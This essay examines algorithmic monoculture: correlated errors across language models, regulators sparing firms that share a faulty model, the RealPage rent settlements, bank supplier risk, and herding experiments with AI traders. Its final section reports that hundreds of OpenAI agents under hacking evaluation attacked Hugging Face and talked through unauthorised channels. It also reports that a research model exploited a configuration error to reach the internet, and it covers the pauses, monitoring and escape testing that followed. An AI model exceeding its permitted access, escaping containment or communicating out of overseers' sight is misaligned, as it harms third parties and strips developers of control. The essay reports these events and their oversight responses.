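Far more companies use AI models than develop them, and many rely on the same few models. If one of these models has a fault, every company using it may break the same rule at once without planning to. This dependence is called algorithmic monoculture, after the practice of planting a single crop that one disease can wipe out. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) is the usual source for the idea, and it showed that employers can end up with worse hires when they all rank applicants with the same algorithm.

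### How often do different models make the same mistake?

Buying from different developers reduces shared errors less than one would expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. Among the questions that both models in a pair got wrong, they counted how often the two had picked the same wrong answer.

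| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if models guessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company shared more mistakes, as did models built on the same underlying design. Accurate models also shared more mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this may be partly because some wrong answers are more plausible than others.

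Forecasts show a similar overlap. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, where 1 would mean the errors always moved together. Combining copies of one model also adds little. If the errors of n forecasters correlate at ρ, the group is equivalent to about n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent forecasters. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of about 0.68 between copies, so ten copies are equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters.

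Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers hiring for similar jobs, each interviewing the top quarter of applicants. If each employer ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants (0.75^20) would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all 20 used the same model, they would interview the same quarter of applicants, and the other 75% would get none.

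Yet in the simulation, employers hired the best people when each used one of the latest models. These models were more alike than models picked at random, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety. Firms that buy the best product available can therefore end up making the same errors, even if they aren't seeking protection.

### Could a shared mistake protect the firms that made it?

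Suppose 80 of a country's 100 hospitals use the same model to read scans, and a fault in it breaks a safety rule. Doctors and other software could take over the work at only 30 of them. A regulator could easily ban one hospital from using the model, but banning all 80 would leave 50 unable to read their scans. The hospitals might escape a ban because so many of them use the same faulty model.

This protection would probably be brief, because the supplier can repair the model for all 80 hospitals at once. The regulator could also fine the hospitals, and the shared fault would probably speed up the cases, as with the SEC's WhatsApp fines.

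Hospitals that noticed the protection might still decide to keep it. Suppose a hospital loses 5 from a ban, and any model has a 10% chance of a serious fault each year. A hospital using the common model is always spared. One using a different model has a 9% chance of a fault that the common model doesn't have (10% × 90%), so it expects to lose 0.45 a year. It would do better to use the common model unless the other model's advantage in quality or price were worth more than 0.45 a year. If half of the other model's faults also appeared in the common one, the expected loss would be 0.25 a year.

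An outsider could hardly tell whether a hospital chose its AI model for protection, because a hospital that wanted the best or cheapest product would buy the same one. The motive would show only if hospitals kept the model after a clearly better one came out. Even then, they might have kept it to avoid the cost of retraining staff and changing software.

### Landlords who used the same software

American landlords have already faced lawsuits over their use of the same software, RealPage's programs for recommending rents. Tenants alleged that landlords shared private information about rents and vacancies through these programs, then followed the recommendations to charge more than they could have under competition.

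On 15 October 2026, a federal court gave final approval to settlements worth $359.9 million with 41 landlords and property managers, according to IBTimes UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025*. The companies deny wrongdoing, and the court did not rule on the allegations. The companies also agreed to change their business practices, according to the official settlement site, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. Claims against RealPage and the landlords that didn't settle continue. A legal expert cited in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) cautioned that the settlements may not be the final word on pricing by algorithm.

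Public authorities also took action against RealPage and landlords that used it. WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active* reports that a judge approved a settlement between RealPage and the Department of Justice that stops the company from using landlords' confidential data to help set rents. North Carolina is still pursuing its own case, alleging that landlords used RealPage to price about a third of the one- and two-bedroom apartments in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas. Greystar, one of the country's largest landlords, paid $7 million to settle with several states.

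Being numerous did not protect the landlords, partly because they could pay damages or stop sharing data without any tenant having to move out. It was also part of the alleged offence, because 41 landlords who pool their private data might be fixing prices, which one landlord using pricing software alone can't do. The case is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if many firms merely made the same mistake.

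The landlords may still have paid less than they gained. The settlement is based on the assumption that tenants overpaid by 2% to 13%, depending on the local market. At 2%, the $360 million fund would equal the overcharge on $18 billion of rent, which is one year's rent on a million apartments at $1,500 a month. The settlement covers rent paid over seven years. If the allegations are true, the total overcharge could have been much larger than the fund, but that would be a reason for higher damages whether there were 41 landlords or two.

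### Banks that rely on the same suppliers

Financial authorities worry about shared AI for a different reason. In February 2025, Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said generative AI could "lead to herding behavior and the concentration of risk", as quoted in Treasury & Risk's *AI's speed presents risks to financial markets* (2025). *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) finds similar concerns in reports by the Bank for International Settlements, the OECD and the Financial Stability Board, which cite the small number of outside suppliers and the chance that similar systems will make many institutions act alike.

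These warnings concern financial stability rather than punishment, but a shared model could recreate the original too-many-to-fail problem. Suppose one bank lends to farmers and another to shipping companies, and both use the same model to judge borrowers. If the model has a 10% chance of badly underestimating defaults, there is a 10% chance that both banks make bad loans. With two independent models, each with the same 10% chance of error, that would fall to 1%. If both banks failed, the regulator would have no healthy bank to sell them to.

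A supervisor who compared the banks' loans would not see the danger, because farming and shipping don't overlap. A charge for correlation would have to account for how banks choose borrowers as well as what they hold. The supervisor could also require banks to use different models, though Kim and colleagues' results suggest this would remove only some of the shared errors.

Sharing a supplier also weakens one of the main objections to Acharya and Yorulmazer's theory, that matching another bank's loans is expensive. A bank that buys the same model as its rival can keep its own speciality and may even save money. It loses something only if the model leads both banks to pursue the same borrowers. A shared supplier would therefore be a convenient way for banks to make themselves more likely to fail together, though the authorities don't accuse banks of doing this on purpose in their warnings.

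The supplier might gain more protection than the banks by becoming too connected to fail. If most banks depended on one company's model, a regulator would hesitate to take the model off the market, even if no other supplier had done anything wrong.

### What would it mean to punish an agent?

When an AI agent breaks a rule, an authority can fine its owner or order the owner to switch it off. Only the owner has money to lose, and having many agents doesn't spread the blame among many offenders. If one company owns 700 agents, a court can hold the company responsible for all of them.

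Switching off an agent stops the harm, but it deters other agents only if they would change their behaviour to avoid being switched off. Even then, the agent may lose little, because its owner can start an identical copy almost immediately. A developer can also penalise a behaviour during training so that the model does it less often. This is closer to redesigning a machine than to punishing an offender, and it can change every future copy at once.

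One experiment gives a little evidence on whether a fine could influence an agent directly. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve staff study, Hansen and Lee (2025) had language models trade for an imaginary currency worth a third of a pound per unit. Changing its value to nothing, or to a million pounds, barely affected how the models traded. Hansen and Lee conclude that models don't respond to money as people do. But the most profitable trade is the same at any exchange rate above zero, so a sensible human might not have traded differently either. A better test would fine the models for one kind of trade and not another.

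### Do agents follow each other?

Hansen and Lee mainly asked whether AI traders follow the crowd. They repeated an experiment that Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals in London. Traders could buy or sell an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each trader saw what earlier traders had done and received a private hint that was right 70% of the time. In this experiment, herding meant ignoring the hint and copying the majority because other traders' choices might reveal what they knew, not because anyone hoped to be rescued.

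In one version, the price fully reflected earlier trades, so copying them was never profitable. The four language models followed their private hints in 61% of decisions on average, compared with 46% for the professionals. In another version, the price adjusted more slowly and copying was sometimes profitable. The models then followed their hints 97% of the time, compared with 51% for the professionals. The models never herded in either version, and when they ignored a hint, they traded against the crowd.

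Most of the models overlooked what they could learn from other people's trades and so missed chances to profit by copying, which means they were not necessarily wiser than the professionals. In the version with the slower price, when Hansen and Lee told the models when herding would be profitable, they herded in 47% of decisions, although it would have been profitable in 82%. An owner who instructs an agent to maximise profit may therefore get more herding than these models showed without that guidance.

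Agents can also make the same mistake without watching each other. Hansen and Lee normally used white hints for good news and blue for bad. When they switched to red for good news and green for bad, one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, made the wrong trade every time. All the traders in a session ran on the same model, so they all got it wrong. The switch did not affect the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Hansen and Lee chose not to study the wider effects of many traders using one model.

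*Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, tested a situation closer to the rescue models. Investors in a fund had to decide whether to withdraw early, and each had more reason to withdraw as more of the others did. When the fund was neither clearly weak nor clearly strong, theory allowed for either everyone or nobody withdrawing.

Simple programs that learned by trial and error settled on a common rule. But if the fund's investment sometimes defaulted, they learned from a few bad experiences to withdraw even when staying would have been better. Language models reasoned about what the others would do and reached different conclusions from the same instructions, so some withdrew and others stayed. The models became more consistent when each received slightly different private information about the fund.

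This suggests that language models would not reliably coordinate to break a rule, even if they knew that an authority would spare a large enough group. Programs that learn by trial and error might do so if training had rewarded it. Neither experiment included such an authority. A direct test could give ten agents a profitable way to break a rule and penalise the offenders only if there were six or fewer.

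Simulated markets don't show conclusively whether similar AI traders are dangerous. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), prices stayed closer to an asset's true value as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. *Machine Spirits* (2026) warns that it is hard to predict whether a market with such traders will produce a bubble.

### The Hugging Face incident and the pauses that followed

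In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. OpenAI said the agents had communicated through channels they weren't authorised to use. They could therefore influence each other, but the size of the group doesn't show that they were seeking safety in numbers. Similar models working on similar tasks may act alike for the same reasons that they make the same errors.

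Taking part in large numbers did not protect the agents from being shut down. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), on 20 July the company closed the service that ran programs for its training work, then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also stopped its most advanced models from working in its research systems wherever they could run code or reach the internet, and reviewed each type of work before letting it resume. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good results, on its latest models intended for release.

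These measures stopped whole classes of work, including work by agents that had done nothing wrong. OpenAI might have treated misbehavior by one agent out of 1,200 as an isolated fault. But hundreds misbehaved, so the problem was more likely to lie in the models or how OpenAI ran them, which was a reason to stop more agents.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no figure for the total cost. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors.

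On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra, a model it was preparing for release, because early evidence suggested that Astra might have dangerous hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power used to train models of that class fell by a further 59%. OpenAI says that work on other models made up for about 85% of the drop.

OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had agents try to escape from its research systems and repaired the weaknesses they found. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, had found further weaknesses in a review earlier in the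 year. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its working safeguards, but neither group had checked the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

OpenAI could stop these agents fairly easily because the pauses affected training and internal research. Stopping agents that customers depend on would be harder. Suppose 1,000 agents arrange ambulances and hospital transport, and human staff could do the work of 50. The owner can replace a single agent that fails, but if all 1,000 have the same fault, new copies will have it too, and switching them all off would leave most patients without transport. The owner and the regulator might then let the agents keep running while someone repaired the model. Going back to an older model would help only if that model didn't have the same fault.
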